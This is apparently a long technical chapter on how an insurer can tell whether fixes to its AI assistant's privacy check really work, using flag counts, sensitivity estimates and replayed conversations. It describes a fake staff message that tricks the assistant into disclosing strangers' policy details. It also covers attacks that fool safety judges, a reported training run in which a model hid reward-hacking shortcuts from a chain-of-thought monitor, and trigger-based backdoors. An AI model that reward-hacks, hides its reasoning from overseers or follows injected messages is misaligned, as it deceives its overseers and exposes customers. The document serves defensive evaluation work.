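Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took cases that broke a policy, deleted only the rules that each case broke, and asked models to judge the cases again. The correct verdict was then "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to enforce written policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. The insurer could run a similar test by replacing its privacy rule with an unrelated one and checking the 340 replies again. If most of the flags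 remained, the check would be applying some standard of privacy other than the insurer's rule, and editing that rule would achieve little.

Exceptions are difficult even for strong models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could read a conversation and a policy and list exactly which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when exceptions and conditions were added, and to 12.9% when the rules were written in invented terminology. A typical mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, although other details showed that the exception didn't apply.

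These scores can't be read as error rates for a check like the insurer's, because each conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. When GPT-5.5 judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already selected, it got the full list right in 51.5% of the cases with exceptions. With the same change, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3%. So it is better to give the check the privacy rule and its exceptions than the insurer's whole rulebook.

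*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is more reassuring about stability. Two models judged random posts under increasingly detailed policies, and 95% of one model's verdicts and 96% of the other's stayed the same throughout. Between 1% and 2% changed from flagged to unflagged when the policy included the reasons for its rules. However, most random posts are probably easy to judge, and a model that ignored the policy would also give consistent verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found this second problem in image checks, which often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy.

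Sandoval and Topcu propose a probe for ready-made classifiers that can't take a policy as input. The probe estimates how likely each verdict is to conflict with the company's own rules. The company can then correct doubtful verdicts without replacing the classifier, but doing so requires access to the classifier's internals.

### From 340 flags to 280

Suppose the insurer adds "unless the customer has recorded authority to deal with that policy" to the rule, and the check applies the exception perfectly. The storm day's count falls from 340 flags to 280, which is still 9 standard deviations above normal. The replies are the same as before, so there are still 190 real violations, which now make up 68% of the flags instead of 56%. Reviewers will waste less time, but customers' details will be no safer.

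Revising the rule and repairing the tool fix different problems, which the insurer can see by replaying the storm conversations that didn't contain the fake staff message. These conversations raised 250 flags with the new tool. Adding the exception to the rule would reduce that to 190, while going back to the old tool without the exception would reduce it to 165. Doing both would reduce it to 105, close to the number on a normal day. Of the two changes, only going back to the old tool prevents any privacy breaches.

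A chart that simply continued after the rule changed would mix these effects. The insurer can keep the record comparable by judging the same saved conversations under both rules. If the next day brings 250 flags under the new rule, the fall appears to be 90. But the storm day had 280 flags under the new rule, so

340 − 250 = (340 − 280) + (280 − 250) = 60 + 30.

The new wording accounts for 60, and only the other 30 could come from a change in customers' questions or the assistant's replies. A difference of 30 between two days could easily be chance. The insurer should also apply the new rule to some ordinary days from before the storm, because the revision may have changed the normal count. It should store the rule version with every verdict.

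Totals can hide mistakes in the new wording, so the insurer also needs to compare individual verdicts. Suppose a first draft of the exception gives these invented results on the storm day's 100,000 conversations:

| | Flag under the new rule | No flag under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flag under the old rule | 265 | 75 |
| No flag under the old rule | 14 | 99,646 |

Under the revised rule, 75 flags disappear instead of 60, and reviewers find that the extra 15 were real violations. Another 14 conversations have new flags, so the new total of 279 looks almost perfect despite the lost violations. Reviewers can find these losses by reading the 89 conversations whose verdicts changed. They should also run the check again with the old rule, as Weng and colleagues did, to estimate how many verdicts would have changed without the revision. Comparing the two rules can't reveal violations that the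 check misses under both, so finding those requires a separate audit of unflagged conversations.

### Why the exception needs a record

If the insurer wrote the exception as "unless the customer is authorised to deal with the policy" and let the check decide from the conversation, the check would have only the customer's word to rely on. A relative without authority, or an impostor, could write "I'm handling this for my mother". The fake staff message already relies on this kind of claim.

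A careless exception would also reduce the number of flags. Suppose that, of the 90 relatives who were wrongly given details, 70 had said they were handling the claim. If the check accepted their word, their flags would disappear along with the 60 for proper disclosures, and the total would fall to 210. An operator that judged revisions by the number of flags would prefer this rule to the correct one.

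Anthropic faced the same question with security work, where professional testers and criminals may make identical requests. It wrote that the difference lies in who is doing the work and "under what authorization", and that it expected to block high-risk requests until it could better restrict access to people it knew to be trustworthy. In biology, it now has a programme that gives verified life science professionals access to several of its models with more permissive safeguards.

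At the insurer, ordinary code can look up whether the logged-in customer has authority over the policy in question and pass the answer to the check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested this approach on AI agents. Without such code, between 20% and 78% of the agents' task runs broke requirements that code could have enforced. Adding the code made those violations impossible, and the agents completed their tasks at least as well.

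That guarantee covers only what the code tests, and it depends on correct data. The record has to identify the person, the policy and how long the authority lasts. Like the lookup tool, the code has to match customers correctly. The assistant must not be able to add an authority to the record at a customer's request, because the record would then contain only the customer's claim. An executor with valid papers would still raise a flag until staff had checked and recorded the papers.

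### Revising during an incident

There are good reasons to revise the rule quickly. A rule that forbids proper replies is faulty even if an attack exposed it. Reviewers who keep opening harmless conversations may start to dismiss flags without reading them closely. Engineers who treat every flag as a failure may train the assistant to refuse authorised relatives. If the check blocks replies instead of only reporting them, those relatives are already not getting answers.

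But the insurer would be changing its measure while still using it to find out what went wrong. If it restored the old tool and revised the rule the same afternoon, the next day's total alone wouldn't show which change had worked. The team would also be basing the exception on one unusual week, under pressure to bring the number down, and a badly worded exception might help the six accounts that were looking for a way past the rule.

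The insurer can avoid most of this by keeping the old rule in force and running the new one alongside it on copies of the same conversations. Its check only reports failures, so waiting a week takes some of the reviewers' time but doesn't stop any customer from getting an answer. Reviewers can label the 60 cases as proper replies in the meantime. If the check were blocking replies, the insurer would have reason to introduce the exception immediately for authority already on record, and to keep scoring every conversation under the old rule until the investigation ended.

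## How can a fix silence the check while the failure continues?

Whatever the insurer changes, its managers will probably judge the result by the daily number of flags. In a shorter form, the earlier formula for daily flags is

flags = real violations × sensitivity + wrong flags.

Wrong flags here include both check errors and flags that come from an overbroad rule.

On the storm day, reviewers found 190 real violations and 150 wrong flags, but they read only flagged conversations. Suppose another 10 violations raised no flag. There were then 200 in all, the sensitivity was 95%, and 200 × 0.95 + 150 = 340. A week later, with customers still writing in about the storm, the count is 245. Any of the three changes in this invented table would produce that number:

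| | Real violations | Sensitivity | Wrong flags | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm day | 200 | 95% | 150 | 340 |
| Half the violations stop | 100 | 95% | 150 | 245 |
| The check misses more | 200 | 47.5% | 150 | 245 |
| The check makes fewer mistakes | 200 | 95% | 55 | 245 |

Customers are safer only if half the violations have stopped. The other two changes are signal suppression, meaning that flags fall without a matching fall in real violations. If the check raises fewer false flags, reviewers benefit because they have less to read and miss nothing new, but it would be misleading to call the lower count proof that the assistant had improved. If the check misses more violations, 105 a day go unnoticed, compared with 10 before.

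The number of flags can even fall while the problem gets worse. With 300 violations, a sensitivity of 30% and the same 150 wrong flags, the insurer would have only 240 flags.

People may have honest, sensible reasons for each change that suppresses flags, such as saving money or reducing the reviewers' workload. The investigator therefore has to look for evidence of the failure outside the flag count.

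### Changing what gets counted

The quickest way to reduce flags is to raise the score at which the check reports a failure. If raising it removed 60 flags, 25 of them on real violations, the check's sensitivity would fall from 95% to 82.5%.

If a fix only raised the check's threshold, every lost flag would have a score between the old threshold and the new one. A real repair usually removes some flags with higher scores too, because the check gave high scores to many of the violations that the repair prevents. An operator can make this comparison only if it stores the scores as well as the verdicts.

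Sensitivity can also fall when nobody has changed the threshold. An update to the main model can shift the scores, as it did in Shire and Kim's experiments, and if it lowers the scores of violations, the check will miss more of them. The check's change log would have no entry for this, but scores would have dropped across all kinds of conversation on the day of the update.

A narrower rule reduces flags by changing what counts as a violation. Suppose the insurer wants fewer flags on relatives' questions and limits its rule to "the amount another person is insured for". The assistant can then tell a man when his neighbour's policy runs out without breaking the rule. Flags and recorded violations both fall, and the check's sensitivity may still be 95%. To detect the continuing failure, reviewers have to label saved conversations by the rule's purpose, which is to keep one customer's affairs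 from another. By that standard, as many customers are exposed as before.

Operators can also keep cases from being checked or counted. To save compute, an engineer might check only one conversation in five and forget to multiply the number of failures by five. The software might skip conversations that end in a time-out, or count repeated flags on one account only once.

If the insurer sent relatives to telephone staff, their 150 flags would disappear at once. But if the staff use the new lookup tool, they may read out the same wrong records, and no check covers phone calls. The violations would then continue, but the equation for the chat assistant would no longer include them. The insurer could detect this by comparing the number of conversations customers opened with the number the check scored, and by looking for a matching rise in phone calls.

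### A check that returns nothing

A check can also run out of tokens before it gives a verdict, and the surrounding software then records a default value. While testing whether commercial language models could serve as safety checks, Leong found that this default can be misleading. The models had to rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 1, replying with only a number in at most 16 tokens. Of 31 models, 12 seemed to rate every prompt, harmful or not, at about 1.0, meaning certainly unsafe.

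Many of the models had used up their 16-token limit on hidden reasoning, and Leong's software recorded their empty answers as 1.0. At that limit, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. Leong had first suspected a side effect of the models' training.

People soon notice a check that flags everything, but with a default of 0, the same three models would have approved all 100 inputs. An operator might well choose that default to keep technical faults from blocking customers.

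A partial failure is harder to notice. Leong reran ten models with a limit of at least 200 tokens, using ten harmless prompts and ten adversarial ones. Every model now gave the harmless prompts an average score of 0.0. But on the adversarial prompts, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid scores, o3-mini returned nine empty answers and o4-mini returned six. If the software had recorded these failures as safe, an engineer who tested only harmless prompts would have found nothing wrong with any of the four models.

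Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate precisely. In Leong's larger test of o3, the adversarial prompts were also longer than the harmless ones and had machine-optimised endings, so it isn't clear whether the harmful content, the length or the endings made the model use more tokens. Whatever the cause, the practical risk is the same, because a check may run out of tokens on the inputs that violate the rule.

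Suppose an engineer at the insurer lowers the check's token limit to save money, and the software records an empty answer as "no violation". The check now fails on 20% of ordinary conversations and 60% of violations. Its sensitivity falls from 95% to 38%, the wrong flags fall from 150 to 120, and

200 × 0.38 + 120 = 196 flags.

The count has fallen by 144, but the assistant is no better. About 20,000 conversations a day have no valid score, which is easy to see if the software records missing scores separately. If it records them as zeros, the investigator has to look for an unusual number of scores at exactly zero, or for check outputs that stop at the token limit. Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure of the check instead of a safe verdict.

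Bajaj calls failures like this "evaluation blindness". A measurement is blind to a failure if its readings look the same as when the system is working, and no other measurement in use reveals the problem. Bajaj separates incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where no signal from the system would be enough to reveal the failure. The insurer's missing scores are an incidental case, because counting them would reveal the fault.

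Bajaj's example of the structural kind is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The code should have calculated a correction separately for each token, but it used an average over the whole text. The usual measures of training progress kept improving even though the calculations behind them were wrong. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification.

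The definition and the bug are useful, but Bajaj's main statistic is weak evidence. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual reviews, weeks or months later. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. The incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, which can't include failures that nobody found. One of Bajaj's six classes of failure is silent by definition, which raises the share. The person who labelled the incidents again, as an independent check on Bajaj, had also written one of the papers the study builds on.

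Some of the incidents also involved no check at all. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, which was not the airline's policy. Bajaj notes that nothing compared the chatbot's claims with the real policy. That is a good reason to install a check, but it isn't evidence of how often existing checks fail. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an operator's own check has stopped working.

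### When violations change form

A check's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of violation, so it can fall when the mix changes, even if the check works exactly as before. Suppose attackers learn to ask for details in a form that the check catches only 25% of the time, and half of the insurer's 200 violations now take that form. The overall sensitivity is

(100 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.25) / 200 = 60%.

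With 150 wrong flags, the count falls from 340 to 270.

This could easily happen after the insurer blocks the fake staff message. The 90 flags in that group would disappear from the chart within the hour, and the block would appear to have worked. But the account holders could return with a new story and ask the assistant to refer to each policyholder only by house number. They could also ask it to post a copy of the policy to a new address. The insurer's check reads only replies, so it would not flag "I've sent the documents", which contains no policy details. In both cases, the lookup tool's log would still show customers' sessions opening strangers' records.

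*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how well automated judges work under this kind of change. Researchers use these judges, usually language models, to decide whether an attack has made a model produce something harmful. The study considers three changes: attacks distort the text a model produces, different models write in different styles, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

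The experiment used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The researchers put them to four open models using five methods, which ranged from just asking to searching automatically for a string that defeats the model's safeguards. People rated answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired others to label 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them about whether an answer was harmful in 95% of cases.

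They compared these labels with the verdicts of four existing judges, including Llama Guard 3. For the comparison of attacks and models, they used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. Earlier tests had found that such judges agreed closely with people, but those tests did not include the distortions that attacks cause.

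People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already rated as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most of the answers and are usually easy to judge. The sample is therefore much harder than normal traffic, so the result doesn't mean that a check on ordinary traffic is no better than chance. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers the other judge missed.

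The study also gives conflicting figures for how many of the 6,642 answers were harmful. It reports 1,437 answers and a share of 78%, but 1,437 is only 22% of the total. The lower figure is more likely, because the study also reports that the ratings for the least harm were the most common. If the lower figure is right, nearly four in five of the first judge's "harmful" verdicts were wrong.

The researchers correct for such mistakes by multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. If the reported rate is 80% and the precision is 40%, the corrected rate is 32%. By the same calculation, the insurer's 340 flags, 56% of which were right, represent 190 real violations. The calculation doesn't count violations that raised no flag, so it misses those hidden by signal suppression.

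The judge can miss many such cases when someone attacks it directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites RobustJudge, an earlier test of 15 attack techniques, in which machine-optimised attacks could make judges rate every harmful output as safe. It also cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. At the insurer, an answer that opens with "I'm sorry, I know this is a difficult time" might go on to disclose information as easily as to refuse.

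An attack can also exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. One of the methods, Best-of-N, retries a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly rates one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten apparent successes. The study found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from such mistakes. Another method uses the judge's verdicts to search for a better attack, so it may find harmless text that the judge rates as harmful.

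An operator that tries many repairs and keeps the one with the fewest flags is running a similar search in the other direction. Suppose the insurer tries 20 useless changes to the assistant's instructions, each on a different ordinary day. If daily flags average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best day would be expected to have about 63 through luck alone. Replaying the same conversations for each change reduces the effect of luck, but the winning change may still hide the failure from the check instead of fixing it. For example, an instruction never to name another policyholder might win because the assistant now writes "next door is covered until March", which the check misses.

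### Training against the signal

Training a model to avoid a check's flags repeats this search thousands of times. The model produces many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a penalty depends on a visible sign of bad behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping either the behaviour or just the sign.

In October 2026, Google disclosed a case of this that involved reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model may write a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Reasoning models often mention such shortcuts in their chain of thought, the text they write before answering. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a second model was much better at catching reward hacking when it read this text than when it read only the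 first model's actions and outputs.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. This was a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training,

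- words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

A better monitor would also have given misleading results, although less so. Suppose it flags every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and no others, and suppose the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the monitor flags 89 and misses 11. By the end there are 126 shortcuts, of which it flags 80 and misses 46. Flags have fallen by 10% while shortcuts have risen by 26%, because the monitor's sensitivity has dropped from 89% to 64%.

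Training probably favored answers that didn't mention a shortcut, which could happen without the model intending to hide anything. Some answers used a shortcut and mentioned it, while others used the same shortcut without mentioning it. If both kinds passed the grader's tests but only the first kind received the penalty, the second kind scored higher, and training made it more common.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But this is one small run and one comparison, and the 26% comes from features associated with shortcuts, not a direct count of shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cited the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned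 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the usefulness of this text for monitoring might be fragile, and advised developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

The case concerns training and a model's private reasoning, so it provides no direct evidence about a rule check on a deployed assistant's replies. The insurer is also in a better position, because removing a neighbour's details from a reply prevents the disclosure, whereas removing a mention of a shortcut from the reasoning leaves the shortcut in place. Penalising replies that the check flags could therefore reduce actual disclosures, as long as the check recognises most of them.

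The danger is the disclosures that the check doesn't recognise. If the insurer trained the assistant with a penalty for each flag, the penalty would apply to 190 of the 200 violations on a day like the storm day, but not to the 10 that the check missed. Training would make the 190 less likely, partly by teaching the assistant to refuse and partly, perhaps, by shifting its wording towards that of the 10. The more the wording shifted, the lower the check's sensitivity would be on the new replies.

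Evidence of this would be in the new conversations, where the assistant might be opening strangers' records as often as before and answering questions about them, while the check flagged fewer of its replies. Testing the check on old conversations would not reveal the problem, because the check would be unchanged and would still flag 95% of the violations from before the training.

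## How can a fix be verified?

A fix should stop the failure without breaking anything that worked before. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026), a study of repairs to AI-written programs, describes three common outcomes. Some repairs remove the security failure and leave the program working. Others remove it but also block legitimate use. The rest look plausible, but the failure is still there or has moved elsewhere. The study therefore treats a repair as provisional until tests confirm that the failure is gone and the program still works.

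Suppose the insurer's engineers have repaired the new lookup tool instead of going back to the old one, blocked the text of the fake staff message, added the exception for relatives with authority on record, and retrained the check to raise fewer false flags. Any of these changes could lower the daily count, including the retraining, even though it protects nobody. The engineers can test much of this before customers use the new version.

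### Replays and variants

The easiest test is to replay the saved conversations that failed. If the failure comes back, the fix doesn't work, but a pass proves fairly little because the engineers used those same conversations to design the fix. For example, a block on the exact text of the staff message would pass this test and still miss reworded copies.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix in ordinary software. A widely used library for unpacking archives accepted files whose names led outside the user's chosen folder, so an attacker could write files elsewhere on the machine. In 2016 its developers added a test that the file's full path must begin with the path of the chosen folder. This stopped the reported attack, but if the chosen folder was called "target", the path of a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" began with the same characters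 and passed the test. The developers closed that gap more than nine years later.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that looks for such gaps before release. One AI agent writes a working attack on a program, another repairs the program, and the first then attacks the repaired version. The system keeps every successful attack, and the final repair has to block them all. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different way to exploit the same weakness after the repair had blocked the original attack.

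They scored each repair on attacks that neither agent had seen, rather than on that list, because a repair can fit the tests that shaped it. Among the attacks that the official fix stops, a single repair attempt blocked 78.1%, and repeated rounds of attack and repair raised this to 84.7%. Even after those rounds, about 15% of these known attacks had no confirmed block.

The system also separates "blocked" from "inconclusive". An attack that fails because the test timed out or the program didn't start doesn't show whether the repair works. The insurer needs the same distinction. If the lookup tool is down during a replay, the assistant will disclose nothing, and a script that checks only for disclosures will record a success.

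Variants of the staff message could reword the memo, translate it, or attribute it to a broker or the police. Variants of the relatives case could involve twins, or a father and son who share a name and address. The engineers can use some of these while they work, but someone else should write another set and withhold it until the end, since even the best filter in the *Rapid Response* experiment did worse on altered attacks.

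### Harmless cases that resemble the failures

An assistant that refused to discuss anyone's policy would pass all of these tests. The insurer should therefore also test the repaired assistant on harmless conversations that closely resemble the failures, because those are the ones an overly broad fix would break.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests fixes on failures that the model being repaired has actually produced, because a model that already refuses a request needs no repair. To find these failures, the researchers selected 15,314 of 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak collections and gave them to eight open models. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, flagged 6,380 answers as unsafe. Another model ranked these by harmfulness, and the researchers read the top 200 for each of the eight models and kept 50, which gave 400 confirmed failures.

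For each failure, a language model then writes 29 neighbouring prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, which keep the intent and change the surface (ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes and one with upper and lower case swapped)
- five benign prompts with the same structure as the original
- five benign prompts that reuse its alarming words.

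If the original prompt was "How do I silence a pistol with household tools?", a benign prompt with the same structure might be "How do I make a bicycle quieter with household tools?" A benign prompt with the same key words might be "When did armies begin to use silenced pistols?"

Canesse and colleagues report both the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the repaired model refuses and the share of benign neighbours that it does not refuse.

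They used the scores to compare four repairs that steer a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. In the simplest method, AST, researchers find a direction r in these numbers that separates refusing from complying, and add it every time:

new activations = old activations + α × r,

where α sets the strength. CAST adds the same r only when the activations look like those of a harmful prompt. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed direction with a learned calculation that should add almost nothing to harmless prompts. Canesse and colleagues tested all four on four of the eight models, using the 50 failures of each. These are the results for two of the models, in percent:

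| | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: benign not refused | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: benign not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2 | 98.8 | 31.2 | 97.1 |
| AST | 87.1 | 28.4 | 88.4 | 47.8 |
| CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 70.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 65.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 73.8 |

AST raised Gemma 4B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 18% to 87%, but it also made the model refuse more than 70% of the benign neighbours, which a test on harmful prompts alone would miss. AdaSteer did as well on the harmful prompts, and the model still answered most of the benign ones. Averaging the two scores would hide both of AST's effects, because its average on Gemma (57.8) is almost the same as the unrepaired model's (58.5).

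A company that checks a repair only with a general test of ability can miss the damage too. With CAST, Llama 8B lost 26.3 points on benign neighbours but only 0.07 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

The ranking of methods differs between models. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model that Canesse and colleagues tested separately, AST preserved 94.5% of benign neighbours but refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts, while AlphaSteer had the highest refusal rate and the lowest preservation rate. An operator therefore has to test a repair on its own system.

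WildGuard also scored the final answers. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample of 202. It missed refusals more often than it mislabeled other answers as refusals, so the true benign scores are probably slightly lower than the published ones. A bigger limitation for anyone reusing the method is that it measures only refusal, and a benign question that gets a useless answer still counts as preserved. AST lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 17.2 points, so some of Gemma's answers probably got worse as well.

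The insurer should score its harmless cases on whether the answer was right. A daughter with recorded authority must receive the correct details of her mother's claim, and a man who asks about his own policy must receive the details of that policy, not his brother's. The harmless cases could include the 60 proper replies to authorised relatives, messages from customers who paste in the fake memo to ask if it is genuine, and messages from customers who quote real emails from the claims department.

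These tests can also expose a repair that hasn't worked. An unrelated benchmark also called *PatchBench* (2026) covers AI agents that repair software vulnerabilities. One of its tests checks whether the repaired program gives correct results on harmless inputs. Without that test, the agents' apparent success rate was 8.1 points higher on average. The researchers read all 18 of one agent's repairs that had failed only this test, and none had fixed the vulnerability.

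### Repairs to the model itself

Sometimes the fault is in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The clearest case is a backdoor, where an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when they contain a secret trigger phrase. The operator may receive only one report of a harmful request that worked. It might then train the model to refuse that request, but the trigger would still work with every other harmful request.

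In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested repairs for this situation. They planted backdoors in several models, mostly with the trigger "Current year: 2026", and gave each repair method a single reported case. In one experiment with a Llama model, 95% of harmful requests with the trigger succeeded before any repair, 92% after ordinary further training, and 94% after a method that also removes parts of the network. Mudjacking, an earlier method for removing backdoors, reduced the rate to 10%, but 97% of the requests still succeeded after it was used on a backdoor planted in a different way. The team's own method, Patcher, reduced the rate to 1% in the first case and zero in the second.

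Patcher first calculates how much a small change to each token of the reported prompt would alter the probability of the unsafe reply. It sorts the tokens into two groups by this number and treats the more influential group as the suspected trigger. It then trains the model to refuse other harmful requests, both with and without the suspected trigger inserted. Two penalties limit how much this training changes the model's behaviour on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

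Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the examples containing the trigger, between 88% and 96% of triggered requests still succeeded. Testing the model on ordinary harmful requests would not have revealed this, because it had refused those all along. Without the two penalties, the attack almost disappeared, but accuracy on the model's normal task, deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, fell from about 93% to 49%, which is no better than chance. An operator that tested only triggered requests or only the normal task would have accepted one of these two bad repairs.

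These results come from backdoors planted in fairly small models, and no human checked the AI judges' verdicts. Poisoned data made up half of the training material in the main experiments, although Patcher also worked at 5%. Patcher needs access to the model's weights, which the insurer doesn't have. But the insurer can still use the test by moving a suspicious phrase from the conversation that failed into unrelated requests and seeing whether those start to fail too.

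A later repair can undo an earlier one. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) repaired models by placing a prefix of 50 learned vectors before every prompt, which steers the model without changing its weights. On a set of provocative prompts, one prefix lowered the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43%. When they trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though they had mixed examples from the first repair into the second round. Averaging two separately trained prefixes returned the rate to 100%. The insurer should therefore keep the test cases from every past incident and rerun them all after each change, including changes that seem unrelated to the old faults.

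### Would the flags have fallen anyway?

The daily count of failures will probably drop once the fixes are live, but it would probably have dropped without them. The storm is over, fewer relatives are writing in, and the holders of the six accounts may have given up or moved on to another insurer. A chart of the daily count with the release date marked can't show whether the fixes or these other changes caused the drop.

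The insurer needs a comparison group of similar conversations over the same period without the fix. In many settings, an operator would give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its customers. It would have to assign whole households to one version, since relatives write in about the same house, and watch for attackers who are blocked in one group and move to the other. Their attacks would inflate the count in the unprotected group and make a filter look better than it is.

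In this case, a random split would leave half the customers exposed to a fault that the insurer already knows about. A safer design sends a copy of each conversation to the unrepaired system, which writes replies that no customer receives. Suppose that two weeks after the storm the live system produces 20 real violations a day and the hidden copy produces 50, against 211 on the storm day (all three figures are invented and allow for violations the check missed). The total has fallen by 191, but

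211 − 20 = (211 − 50) + (50 − 20) = 161 + 30.

The change in customers' conversations accounts for 161 of the 191 fewer violations, and the fixes account for the other 30. The fixes prevent 60% of the violations that would otherwise occur, which is useful but well below the 91% the chart suggests. As with replays, the comparison is less reliable for long conversations.

Any comparison is slow when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this in experiments on its users. Staff label a sample to learn how often each risk score corresponds to a real violation, then use the scores of all the content in each group to estimate its violations. This takes much less work than labelling more cases. The method would be risky at the insurer if a fix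 had changed the assistant's wording, because the same score might no longer mean the same risk.

### The saved storm day after the fixes

Replaying the whole storm day avoids the problem of changing traffic. The insurer runs the 100,000 saved conversations through the repaired system, and the retrained check raises 70 flags, of which reviewers find 50 to be real violations. The original day had 340 flags, 190 of them real, so flags have fallen by 79% and flagged violations by 74%.

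The insurer tests whether the check has become less sensitive by giving it known violations. Reviewers take confirmed disclosures, replace the names, and rewrite them in the style of the assistant's current replies, because the check might recognise old wording more easily. Engineers add these to the stream that the check reads, list them separately, and make sure that none reaches a customer. The old check flags 180 of the 200 inserted violations (90%), and the retrained one flags 120 (60%).

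The insurer had supposed that the old check caught 95% of violations, so even the starting point was too optimistic. Dividing the flagged violations by the measured sensitivity gives an estimate of all of them:

| | Flags | Flagged violations | Sensitivity | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm day as it happened | 340 | 190 | 90% | 190 / 0.9 ≈ 211 |
| Same day after the fixes | 70 | 50 | 60% | 50 / 0.6 ≈ 83 |

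The number of flagged violations fell by 74%, from 190 to 50, but real violations fell by only 61%. Running an unchanged copy of the old check alongside the new one should confirm this. The old check would flag 90% of the 83 remaining violations, or about 75. The drop from 190 to 75 is therefore due to fewer violations, and the drop from 75 to 50 is due to the new check missing more of them. Pinterest takes a similar precaution when its engineers update the risk scores they use for sampling. They calculate the results with both the old and the new scores and confirm that the two agree.

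The estimate of 83 violations is rough, because with 200 inserted cases the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 53% to 67%, which gives between 75 and 94 violations. The choice of inserted cases may affect the estimate more. Suppose the new check catches 90% of disclosures that state a detail outright and 30% of those that only imply it, and the insurer inserted equal numbers of each. If four in five of the remaining real violations only imply the detail, the check's sensitivity to real violations overall is 42%, and 50 flagged violations would mean a total of about 119.

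When reviewers can't read every flag, the insurer has to correct for wrong flags as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Specificity is the share of proper replies that the check leaves alone. With 70 flags in 100,000, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.98%, the formula gives 0.083%, the same 83 violations. With a specificity of 99.97%, it would give 67. Dobi and colleagues point out that false positives distort the result more than missed cases do when violations are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak check. Reusing an old measurement of the check after the main model changes also assumes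 that the check behaves the same way with the old and new versions.

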